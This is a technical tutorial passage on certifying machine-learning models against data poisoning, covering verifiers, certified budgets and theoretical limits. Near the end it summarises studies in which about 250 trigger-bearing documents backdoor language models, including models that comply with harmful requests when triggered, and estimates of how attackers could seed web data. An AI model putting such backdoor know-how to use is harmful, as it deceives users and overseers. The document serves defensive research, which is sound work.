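In the one-feature example, contradictions appear quickly because no classifier can give the test input its target label if a point at 1 and a point at 2 both keep their labels. With p features, a contradiction can take p + 2 conditions, so even a solver that always branches on the points in a contradictory group may need about (p + 2)^k branches, as in the search based on Helly's theorem. Using tighter values of M and finding good attacks early remove many branches, but because finding r is NP-complete, no encoding makes the search fast on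 all data unless P = NP.

### Solving the data in blocks

RobustRange, a tool by Gupta and colleagues, keeps each search small by randomly dividing the training set into blocks. It solves the label-flip program for each block separately, with the same test input and target label, and adds up the minima.

The sum is a lower bound on r. To see why, take a classifier that gives x its target label and makes r errors on the whole training set, and let r_j be the number of those errors in block j. The solver could choose this classifier for block j, so the block's minimum is at most r_j. The r_j add up to r, so the minima add up to at most r. (The paper's own proof argues that if the sum were too large, every block's minimum would be too large. In fact, this has to be true of only one block, which is still enough for a contradiction.)

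The bound loses precision because each block can use a different classifier. In the example with 30 points, suppose the points are divided into ten blocks, each with one point from each position. Each block needs one flip, so the sum is 10, which equals r. If the points are divided into three blocks, one for each position, every block contains only one label and needs no flips, so the sum is 0. Both bounds are valid, so a user could try several random divisions and keep the largest sum.

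With many features, the bound can be zero for every division into small blocks. A linear classifier with p features has p weights and a bias, so it can produce any desired scores on p + 1 points unless the points line up in a special way (three on one line, for example). If a block has at most p training points, some classifier fits all their labels and also gives x its target label, so no labels in the block need to be flipped. The film reviews represented with BERT, for example, have 768 features, and even with 20 blocks, the smallest number the paper mentions, each block has only 346 points.

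A block can also need no flips when it has more points than features. The digit data has 16 features and 1,404 images, so 20 blocks would have about 70 images each. Suppose x is a 0 and the target label is 4. The block needs a flip only if no flat boundary puts x on the side of the 4s and all the block's 0s on the other side. With so few 0s in 16 dimensions, x usually lies far enough outside the group of 0s for such a boundary to exist.

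To find an upper bound on r, RobustRange adds n + 1 copies of x with the target label to the training set, where n is the number of training points, and trains an ordinary linear classifier. If the classifier gives x the target label, it makes at least r errors on the original data. The tool trains ten classifiers and keeps the smallest error count. The next table shows the average bounds over all test inputs.

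| Data set | Features | Training points | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0 or 4 | 16 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 |
| Letters, D or O | 16 | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.16 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 768 | 6,920 | 0.00 | 1,141.54 |
| Loans | 18 | 11,200 | 111.21 | 3,548.16 |
| Tweets, word-based | 300 | 18,000 | 7.70 | 4,256.26 |
| Census | 41 | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 |

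Computing the lower bound took less than four minutes per test input on average, and computing the upper bound took less than two. On the census data, the lower bound was zero for about 85% of the test inputs but above 500 for 5% of them, so the tool can give a useful certificate for some predictions even when it gives none for most.

The upper bounds are also hard to interpret, because r counts every label that the best classifier gets wrong, including labels that no linear classifier could fit alongside the rest. When Gupta and colleagues represented the film reviews by their words, the average upper bound was 1,758 flips, a quarter of the training set. IP-Relabel, which attacks one particular trained model, selected an average of only 67 flips on the same data, and retraining with those flips gave the target label in 61% of cases. Many of the 1,758 flips are therefore probably needed only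 to make the data perfectly separable, which an attacker doesn't need to do.

### Encoding every step of training

To verify an actual learner, we have to describe its training in the program. Sosnin and colleagues do this for gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Gradient descent starts from initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss on a small batch of training points.

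For a linear classifier with hinge loss and labels of +1 and −1, a training point affects a step only if its label times its score is below 1. Let h_i be a switch that equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. With learning rate α and a batch B of |B| points, each step changes the weights by

(α/|B|) Σ h_i y_i x_i,

where the sum runs over the points in the batch. If the weights and bias start at zero, every score in the first step is zero, so every h_i is 1. The new weights are then proportional to the sum of y_i x_i, and sorting would be enough to verify label changes. From the second step on, the scores depend on the labels used earlier, so flipping one label can determine whether another point affects the weights at all.

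Sosnin and colleagues turn all of these quantities into variables: the possibly altered features and labels, a switch marking each altered point, and the scores, h_i and weights at every step. Constraints apply the final weights to the test inputs, and the solver maximises the number of wrong predictions. Because it now maximises, an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case number of errors, and the relaxation gives an upper bound, which is the certificate. The same altered training set is used for all the test inputs, as in Ooi's program for ensembles.

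This program is harder than those for verifying a finished network against altered inputs. The weights are variables here, not known numbers, and they multiply other variables, so the constraints are quadratic. The program also grows with the length of training. With 80 training points and four passes through the data, it needs 320 switches for the h_i alone. A hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, would add 32,000 more, because each unit can be on or off for each point in each pass.

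The guarantee holds for one set of initial weights and one order of the data, so retraining with a new random seed requires a new proof. An altered point replaces the original in every batch, so the method covers relabelling, limited changes to features, and replacement by any point from a bounded region. It doesn't cover insertions or removals that would shift other points into different batches.

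### Making the training program solvable

The program uses big-M constraints for the switches at every step and for the final predictions. Each M has to cover every score that could occur, and the uncertainty accumulates over the steps, so the constraints on the final predictions are the loosest. Computing the highest and lowest possible score for each test input would tighten them, but each calculation is about as hard as the original problem. Sosnin and colleagues instead use one artificial input that can lie anywhere in a region containing all the test inputs. Two calculations then give bounds valid for every test input. If the solver runs out of time, the bounds are looser but still valid.

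Replacement causes another problem because if any training point might become any other point, the program needs loose bounds for all of them, even though the attacker can replace only a few. The improved version keeps the original points fixed and adds one free point for each replacement in the budget, so only the free points need loose bounds. Switches control which original point's contribution to the weight update is swapped for that of a free point.

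Sosnin and colleagues also add a local search, which relies on the altered data determining everything else in the program. It takes the best attack found so far, exchanges a few altered points for unaltered ones, retrains many candidates at once on a graphics processor, and passes any improvement back to the solver. In a test on Iris with eight arbitrary replacements among 80 training points, the tighter constraints improved the certificate faster but hardly helped the solver find better attacks. Adding the local search produced strong attacks early and greatly shortened the time needed to prove the best one optimal.

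### What the solver could prove

All the experiments used a single linear layer, with a limit of one hour and eight processor threads per problem. The most informative experiment used Halfmoons, an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents of points, with 100 points for training and 40 for testing. Sosnin and colleagues expanded the two coordinates into nine polynomial features so that a linear model could follow the curved boundary. The solver proved the exact worst-case accuracy for up to five label flips. With six or more flips, it reached the time limit and gave only bounds.

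There are only about 79 million ways to flip up to five of the 100 training labels, or 5%, so retraining this small model on all of them would be slow but feasible. The local search can already settle budgets of up to about four flips by trying every possibility, so the solver barely goes beyond enumeration for label flips at this size. It offers more when the attacker can change features, because enumeration is then impossible.

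The solver also handled a regression problem with data from 320 diabetes patients. The attacker could change 50 labels by up to 0.5 and tried to maximize the training loss. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. This result concerns the training process, not the robustness of any prediction.

Incomplete methods that track an interval for each weight through gradient descent certified 0% accuracy in all of these experiments. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the data sets, which are smaller than those in earlier work. Their mixed-integer program starts from the same kind of interval bounds and tightens them, so its certificate is never weaker, even when the solver runs out of time.

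### Wide networks as support vector machines

Another way to make the program smaller is to describe only the result of training, not the steps. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) does this for very wide neural networks. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it with a regularised hinge loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine that measures similarity between inputs with the neural tangent kernel. The kernel value Q_ij measures how strongly a training step on input i affects the output for input j, averaged over the random initial weights. It depends only on the features and the network's design, so flipping labels doesn't change it.

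The support vector machine gives each training point an importance α_i between 0 and a constant C. Its prediction on x is the sign of the sum of y_i α_i Q_xi, where Q_xi is the kernel value for x and training point i. Define the margin of point i as

m_i = y_i Σ_j y_j α_j Q_ij.

Training is a convex problem, so simple conditions on each point describe its solutions exactly:

| Importance | Margin |
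|---|---|
| α_i = 0 | m_i ≥ 1 |
| between 0 and C | m_i = 1 |
| α_i = C | m_i ≤ 1 |

The program includes these conditions as constraints. Each labelled training point needs two switches to select the row of the table and one for its label, so m points require 3m switches. A label is either +1 or −1, so linear constraints can represent its product with another bounded variable exactly. This makes the program linear, unlike the one for gradient descent. It also avoids the usual difficulty in choosing M, because the absolute value of each margin is at most C times the sum of |Q_ij| over j, and the smallest safe values of M differ from this bound by only 1.

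These steps are exact when the attacker changes only labels. When the attacker changes features instead, the kernel values also become variables, and their products with the α_i have no exact linear form. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, relaxes these products, so its method is incomplete.

The certificate is exact for the support vector machine and for networks of infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the difference in output is, with high probability, at most a constant times ln(w)/√w. Nobody has worked out the constants, so a user can't tell whether a particular network is wide enough for its certificate to hold.

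### Exact answers with few labels

Sabanayagam and colleagues applied the method to graph neural networks, which classify items such as research papers using their features and the links between them. These tasks often have few labels, which keeps the program small. The experiments used 10 labelled items per class, or 20 for the citation data set Citeseer. With two classes, certifying one prediction took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

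On a two-class version of the citation data set Cora-ML with 20 labels, flipping one label reduced the certified accuracy to 79.1% for the most robust design and 52.8% for another. A network that ignored the links had a certified accuracy of 22.7%. With four flips, no prediction by any of the designs was robust. But when the attacker had to use the same four flips against 50 test items at once, between 38% and 46% of the predictions stayed the same on average, depending on the graph network. Computing this joint result took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days.

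Twenty labels with two classes allow only 1,048,576 labellings, so retraining a support vector machine on all of them would take about 17 minutes at a millisecond each. Sabanayagam and colleagues nevertheless describe enumeration as infeasible beyond one or two flips. The solver is more useful on the full Citeseer data, where six classes and 120 labels give about 6 × 10^13 possible training sets with up to six flips. Certifying one prediction exactly took between one and 30 minutes. A standard graph network classified 66% of the test items correctly, but only 10.7% of the items were still certified after one flip and none after two. Because the method is exact, these low figures reflect fragile predictions rather than loose bounds.

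The number of labels is still the main limit on this program. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* puts the practical maximum at a few hundred training points, and removes the limit by choosing a smaller C. If C times the sum of |Q_ij| over j is at most 1 for every point i, no margin can exceed 1, whatever the labels are. Every α_i then equals C, the switches for the table rows become unnecessary, and sorting gives the breaking number. With this choice of C, the method certified some CIFAR-10 predictions against 1,000 label flips, 2% of the training set. A small C can reduce accuracy, but accuracy remained competitive in the paper's tests.

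## Reading a proven budget: what keeps it small

The table compares certified budgets from the previous sections. All but one of them are below 2% of the training data.

| Learner and data | Permitted change | Training points | Certified budget | Share of the data | Smallest attack found | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree of depth 2, greyscale digits | Removal | 13,007 | 64 | 0.5% | Nobody searched | 38 of 100 test images |
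| Decision tree, digits | Removal | 13,007 | 192 | 1.5% | Nobody searched | One test image |
| Nearest neighbours, MNIST | Removal | 60,000 | 180 | 0.3% | 180 or fewer for 23% of inputs | 75% of test inputs |
| Least squares, Nightlights | Removal | 3,895 | 28 | 0.7% | 110 | Sign of one coefficient |
| Least squares, Cash Transfer (non-poor, period 8) | Removal | 4,543 | 4 | 0.09% | 5 | Sign of one coefficient |
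| Any linear classifier, census data | Relabelling | 80,136 | 87 on average | 0.1% | 2,542 on average | Bound above zero for 15% of test inputs |
| Linear model trained by gradient descent, Halfmoons | Relabelling | 100 | 5 | 5% | Exact worst case known | Joint accuracy on 40 test inputs |
| Vote of models on 1,200 parts, MNIST | Insertion or removal | 60,000 | 300 | 0.5% | Nobody searched | 83.8% of test images, jointly |
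| Vote of models on 50 parts, CIFAR-10 | Insertion or removal | 50,000 | 10 | 0.02% | Nobody searched | 58.4% of test images, jointly |

The decision-tree figures come from Drews and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour figures from Li and colleagues, and the least-squares figures from Rubinstein and Hopkins. The census bounds come from Gupta and colleagues, the Halfmoons result from Sosnin and colleagues, and the voting results from Ooi. The published least-squares figures, 29 and 5, are lower bounds on the breaking number, so the certified budgets are 28 and 4.

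### Comparing budgets

A larger budget in this table doesn't mean a more robust learner, partly because the budgets assume different attackers. A nearest-neighbour prediction can withstand 101 deletions but change after two relabellings, so 180 removals and 180 label flips are very different guarantees. A guarantee against one kind of attack only sometimes implies a guarantee against another. A certificate against k replacements also covers k relabellings, but one against k insertions and deletions covers only k/2 replacements, so the budget of 300 changes in the MNIST voting row covers only 150 replaced images.

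Authors also count the same attack differently. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) lets an attacker with budget b remove up to b points and then add up to b others. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) counts every insertion and deletion separately, so the same attacker would have a budget of 2b.

Some figures are maxima over test inputs, including those from Antidote's test procedure. The procedure starts with a budget of 1 and keeps doubling it, each time trying only the inputs it certified in the previous round. When it can't certify any of them, it searches between the last two budgets for the largest one at which it can still certify at least one input. The budget of 192 for one image therefore doesn't indicate what to expect for other images.

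An average can also be misleading. On the census data, RobustRange's lower bound averages 87 flips, but it is zero for about 85% of the test inputs, so the average for the remaining inputs is about 580. A curve showing the share of test inputs certified at each budget would be more informative than a maximum or an average.

### Predictions that really are fragile

A small certified budget may simply be correct. In the Cash Transfer regression in the table, the breaking number is exactly 5, so a better verifier could not raise the certified budget.

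An attack only slightly larger than the certified budget is therefore good evidence of fragility. For non-poor households in period 10 of the same study, the breaking number is at least 20 and the smallest known attack uses 26 deletions, so a perfect verifier could raise the certified budget by at most six.

This kind of fragility is common in regression, even when a result is statistically significant. Moitra and Rohatgi cite work by Broderick, Giordano and Meager, who overturned significant conclusions in several economics studies by dropping less than 1% of the data. Suppose 10,000 measurements follow a normal distribution and their mean is three standard errors above zero, which most researchers would accept as good evidence of a positive effect. The mean is then only 0.03 standard deviations above zero, and deleting the 113 largest measurements brings it to zero. With a million measurements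 and a mean still three standard errors above zero, deleting about 880 of them, or 0.09% of the data, is enough. Statistical significance doesn't rule this out because it measures how easily random variation could produce the effect, not how easily an attacker could remove it by choosing which points to delete.

More accurate models aren't necessarily harder to attack. Gao and colleagues attacked nearest neighbours, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, and found that accurate methods such as convolutional networks were often more vulnerable. They suggest that memorising the training data makes it easier to attack a model's prediction on a single input. Two common ways of reducing memorisation, dropout and a penalty on large weights, didn't help.

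### Loose bounds and weak attacks

When the smallest known attack is much larger than the certified budget, the bound could be loose or the attack could be larger than necessary. For Nightlights, the breaking number is between 0.7% and 2.8% of the data. In the seven Oregon regressions, the smallest known attack is between 3.3 and 3.8 times the lower bound.

A better search can show that a gap between an attack and a lower bound comes mostly from a weak attack. Moitra and Rohatgi built data sets of 1,000 points in which a small group determines the coefficient of interest, so deleting that group brings the coefficient to zero. When the group was small, the greedy search deleted about 30 times as many points as their own attack. Their lower bound was within a small constant factor of their own attack, so most of the gap came from the greedy search.

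They got a different result on the Boston Housing data when they estimated the effect of large-lot zoning on house values, controlling for the number of rooms and access to highways. The greedy search and their own method both found attacks that delete about 8% of the data (38 to 40 districts), and the lower bound was 22.4 districts. The conclusion about zoning is probably fragile, since the two searches gave similar results and the upper and lower bounds are within a factor of two.

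Running a tighter version of the same verifier can show that a loose bound caused a failure. In the depth-3 experiment on black-and-white digits, Antidote certified 37 more images when it kept cases separate than when it merged them, so loose bounds caused at least 37 of the merged version's 85 failures.

On certain data, some methods prove a budget well below the true one, however long they run. Rubinstein and Hopkins constructed a regression whose coefficient keeps its sign after the removal of any 158 points, then altered one feature slightly so that a few deletions reverse the sign. A method whose output varies smoothly with the data gives nearly the same budget for both data sets. That budget must be small to be valid for the fragile data set, so it is also small for the robust one.

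RobustRange often returns a lower bound of zero only because its blocks are small, so a zero is not evidence of fragility. For nearly 60% of the census inputs, its upper bound is around 3% of the training set, so when the lower bound is zero, the two bounds are more than 2,000 flips apart.

### Running out of time or memory

A verifier may also stop before it reaches a conclusion. Drews and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the final bounds prove nothing, the computer runs out of memory, or the attempt takes more than an hour. The share of certified inputs alone doesn't show which of these happened.

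More computing power helps only with some failures. In the depth-4 experiment where Antidote always timed out with separate cases, the merged version took only about 0.7 seconds per image, but its final bounds failed to prove robustness for 14 of 15 images. More time would not help the merged version because it already finishes, but the version with separate cases might certify more images if it could finish.

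Loose bounds can cause a timeout. Sosnin and colleagues attribute the limit of five flips on the Halfmoons data to the relaxation, which gets weaker as the attacker's budget grows. A solver's log records the best attack and the best bound over time. If the gap between them was still shrinking when the solver stopped, a longer run is worth trying. If the bound had hardly moved for most of the run, a tighter encoding is more likely to help.

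### When no accurate learner could do much better

The task itself may also limit the budget. In their Lethal Dose Conjecture, Wang and colleagues propose that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, then no learner can remain accurate when more than about N/n of its N training points are poisoned.

Suppose a learner needs 500 clean examples to classify a given image reliably, and the training set has 50,000. Under the conjecture, the limit is around 100 poisoned points, or 0.2% of the data. Doubling the training set doubles the limit to 200 points but leaves the share unchanged. These figures are only rough orders of magnitude because the conjecture omits a constant factor. The intuition is that if one training point in 500 is poisoned, a random sample of 500 contains one poisoned point on average.

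The formal statement concerns a single input x and its most likely label. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some plausible learner gives x that label with at least a fixed probability. Then for every learner and every training-set size N, an attacker can reduce the probability of that label to at most one divided by the number of labels, using an expected number of insertions and deletions proportional to N/n. "Plausible" excludes learners that ignore the data. A learner that always predicts white withstands any poisoning budget, so such a limit can apply only to accurate learners.

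Voting comes close to this limit. Splitting 50,000 points into parts of 500 gives 100 models. If 70 of them vote for the right label and 20 for the runner-up, counting votes certifies about 25 insertions or deletions, a quarter of the conjecture's rough figure. If the conjecture is true, voting is optimal up to a constant factor, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible.

This suggests improving how the models use data rather than improving the verifier. Wang and colleagues trained the voting models with a wider range of altered copies of the training images. The models then needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on the traffic signs in GTSRB. Wang and colleagues could therefore split the training set into more, smaller parts, which doubled the certified budgets on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled them on GTSRB at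 similar certified accuracy.

### What is known about the conjecture

Wang and colleagues prove the relationship for two simple tasks. In the first, each of m possible inputs has its own label, which reveals nothing about the others, so a learner can only memorise. Learning an input's label takes a number of examples proportional to m. With 10,000 inputs and 50,000 training points, each input appears about five times, and deleting those five points removes all the evidence about its label. In the second task, the examples fall into k recognisable groups, and the learner only has to learn each group's label. This takes a number of examples proportional to k, and tampering with a share of the data proportional to 1/k is enough to defeat any plausible learner.

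They also study classes whose points follow a round normal distribution. For these classes, they prove a lower limit on n and an upper limit on the size of the attack. Both limits are consistent with the conjecture, but they don't show whether n is much larger than its lower limit when the classes are hard to tell apart.

The conjecture can't hold for every task with the same constant, because it is far too pessimistic when labels are noisy. Suppose there is only one input and 51% of its labels are white. A majority vote needs about 4,100 labels to come out white 90% of the time. With a million labels, the conjecture suggests a limit of about 240 poisoned points. But white leads by about 20,000 votes, so the attacker has to delete about that many white labels to overturn the majority. The ratio between these two figures grows without limit as the split approaches 50%, because the number of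 labels needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, while the lead shrinks only in proportion to the margin.

The conjecture also concerns attacks on a single test input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture can overestimate the power of attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy, because different test inputs may require different poisoned points.

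### Theorems about the best possible learner

Gao and colleagues proved earlier that every learnable class of classifiers remains learnable, and the learner can certify its predictions, even if the attacker's budget grows with the training set, as long as it is a vanishing share of that set. A class is learnable if enough clean examples bring the error as low as desired whenever some classifier in the class is perfect.

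The proof builds on voting. For example, if an attacker can change √N of N points, a defender can divide the data into N^(3/4) parts of N^(1/4) points each. Once N is large, each part has enough points to train an accurate model, and the share of parts the attacker can affect shrinks towards zero as N grows. But if the budget is a fixed share of the data, the attacker can push a linear classifier's expected error towards 100% on some tasks.

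The critical share can be small even for well-behaved data. Gao and colleagues show that the critical budget is on the order of N/√d when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. In high dimensions, most points on a sphere lie close to any given boundary through its centre, so tilting the boundary slightly changes many predictions. With 10,000 features, the critical budget is on the order of 1% of the data.

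*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) derives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee when a fixed share η of the training points is replaced. If some classifier in the class is perfect, this error is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with a bias, d is the number of features plus one, so with 99 features and 0.1% of the data replaced, dη is 10%. The paper's learner also certifies a budget of about ηN for all but roughly a share dη of inputs. The theorem doesn't bound the running time, so it doesn't provide a practical verifier.

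Noisy labels make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose the task is to predict the toss of a fair coin from 10,000 earlier tosses. An attacker who knows the next result and can change 100 of the earlier ones can reverse the majority about 95% of the time. A learner that predicts the majority is then almost always wrong, although guessing would be right half the time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has this kind of weakness on some task. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomised learners can do better. The best guarantee is an error about √(dη) higher than the best classifier's, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example with 99 features, this is about 32 percentage points. Deterministic verification cannot directly use this advantage of randomness, because a prediction counts as robust only if its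 output is fixed.

In the worst case, both formulas fit the idea behind the Lethal Dose Conjecture, that the tolerable share of poisoned examples is roughly one divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn. When the class contains a perfect classifier, learning to an error of ε takes about d/ε clean examples, and the tolerable share is about ε/d. With noisy labels, learning takes about d/ε² examples, and the tolerable share is about ε²/d. The task with 51% white labels shows that a particular task can be much easier to protect than the worst one.

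To judge whether the task explains a small budget, one can train the learner on subsets of increasing size and note the size n at which its predictions become reliable. If the certified budget is already close to N/n, where N is the size of the full training set, a learner that needs less data is a more promising remedy than a tighter verifier. The comparison is less useful when labels are noisy, because N/n may then be far below the true limit.

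### Budgets that are not small

The shares in the table are typical, but larger ones are possible. Moitra and Rohatgi certified that some of the Boston Housing regressions with two features withstand the deletion of more than half the districts.

Having only two features helps because two coefficients take few points to estimate and the bounds are easier to compute. The strength of the relationship also matters. These results are the best among many regressions, and they concern the sign of a coefficient rather than the label of a test input. For classification, 13.1% of the least-squares predictions on handwritten ones and sevens withstand changes to 5% of the labels.

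### How many points an attacker can plant

A certified budget that is a small share of the training set may still be a useful guarantee if it is at least as large as the number of points an attacker can plant. If a website accepts at most 20 examples from each user, a budget of 28 covers one dishonest user, whether the training set has 4,000 points or 4 million.

For large language models, the number of poisoned documents an attack needs can be small relative to the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports experiments on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, trained on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, and the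 attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the phrase but behaved normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning, where the attack made models comply with harmful requests containing the trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

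For prompts containing the trigger, any valid certificate for these models would therefore have to cover fewer than 250 inserted documents. That is a tiny share of the training data, and it would reflect real fragility in the models. More clean data may help so little because almost none of it contains the trigger, so almost none can counteract the poisoned examples. Adding a trigger to an ordinary prompt makes it a different input, which the original prompt's certificate wouldn't cover, so a defender would have to certify each prompt as it arrives.

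The figure of 250 doesn't apply to every attack. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a backdoor in agent models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. After the later stages of training, 250 documents gave a success rate of zero, even when one success in 32 attempts was enough to count. The researchers trained each model only once, but the result suggests that some attacks need many more documents.

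An attacker also has to post more documents than end up in the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, an attacker would need to post on about 192,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages and describes this as feasible with automated commenting. A certificate's budget should be compared with the 250 documents that reach the training set, not the number of pages.

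Other attacks can plant far more. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, for about $60. That is 40,000 items. A certificate for 300 items would be almost worthless against this attack. A certificate for 0.1% of such a collection would cover ten times as many items as the attack plants, but none of the verifiers in the table has produced one at that scale.

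### Checks for a reported certificate

- Find out whether the attacker may remove, insert, relabel or replace points, and whether a replacement counts as one change or two.
- Check whether the number is a certified budget or a lower bound on the breaking number, which is one higher.
- Note what stays the same under attack: one prediction, the sign of a coefficient, or the accuracy on a whole test set.
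- Look for the share of test inputs certified at a fixed budget, since a maximum or an average can hide many failures.
- Make sure that the proof covers all of training, including tuning, rescaling and the random seed.
- Compare the budget with the smallest known attack, and ask how thorough the search for attacks was.
- Separate the inputs that ran out of time or memory from those whose bounds were inconclusive.
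- Estimate how many clean examples the task needs, and whether its labels are noisy.
- Convert the share into a number of training points, and compare it with the number an attacker could plant.
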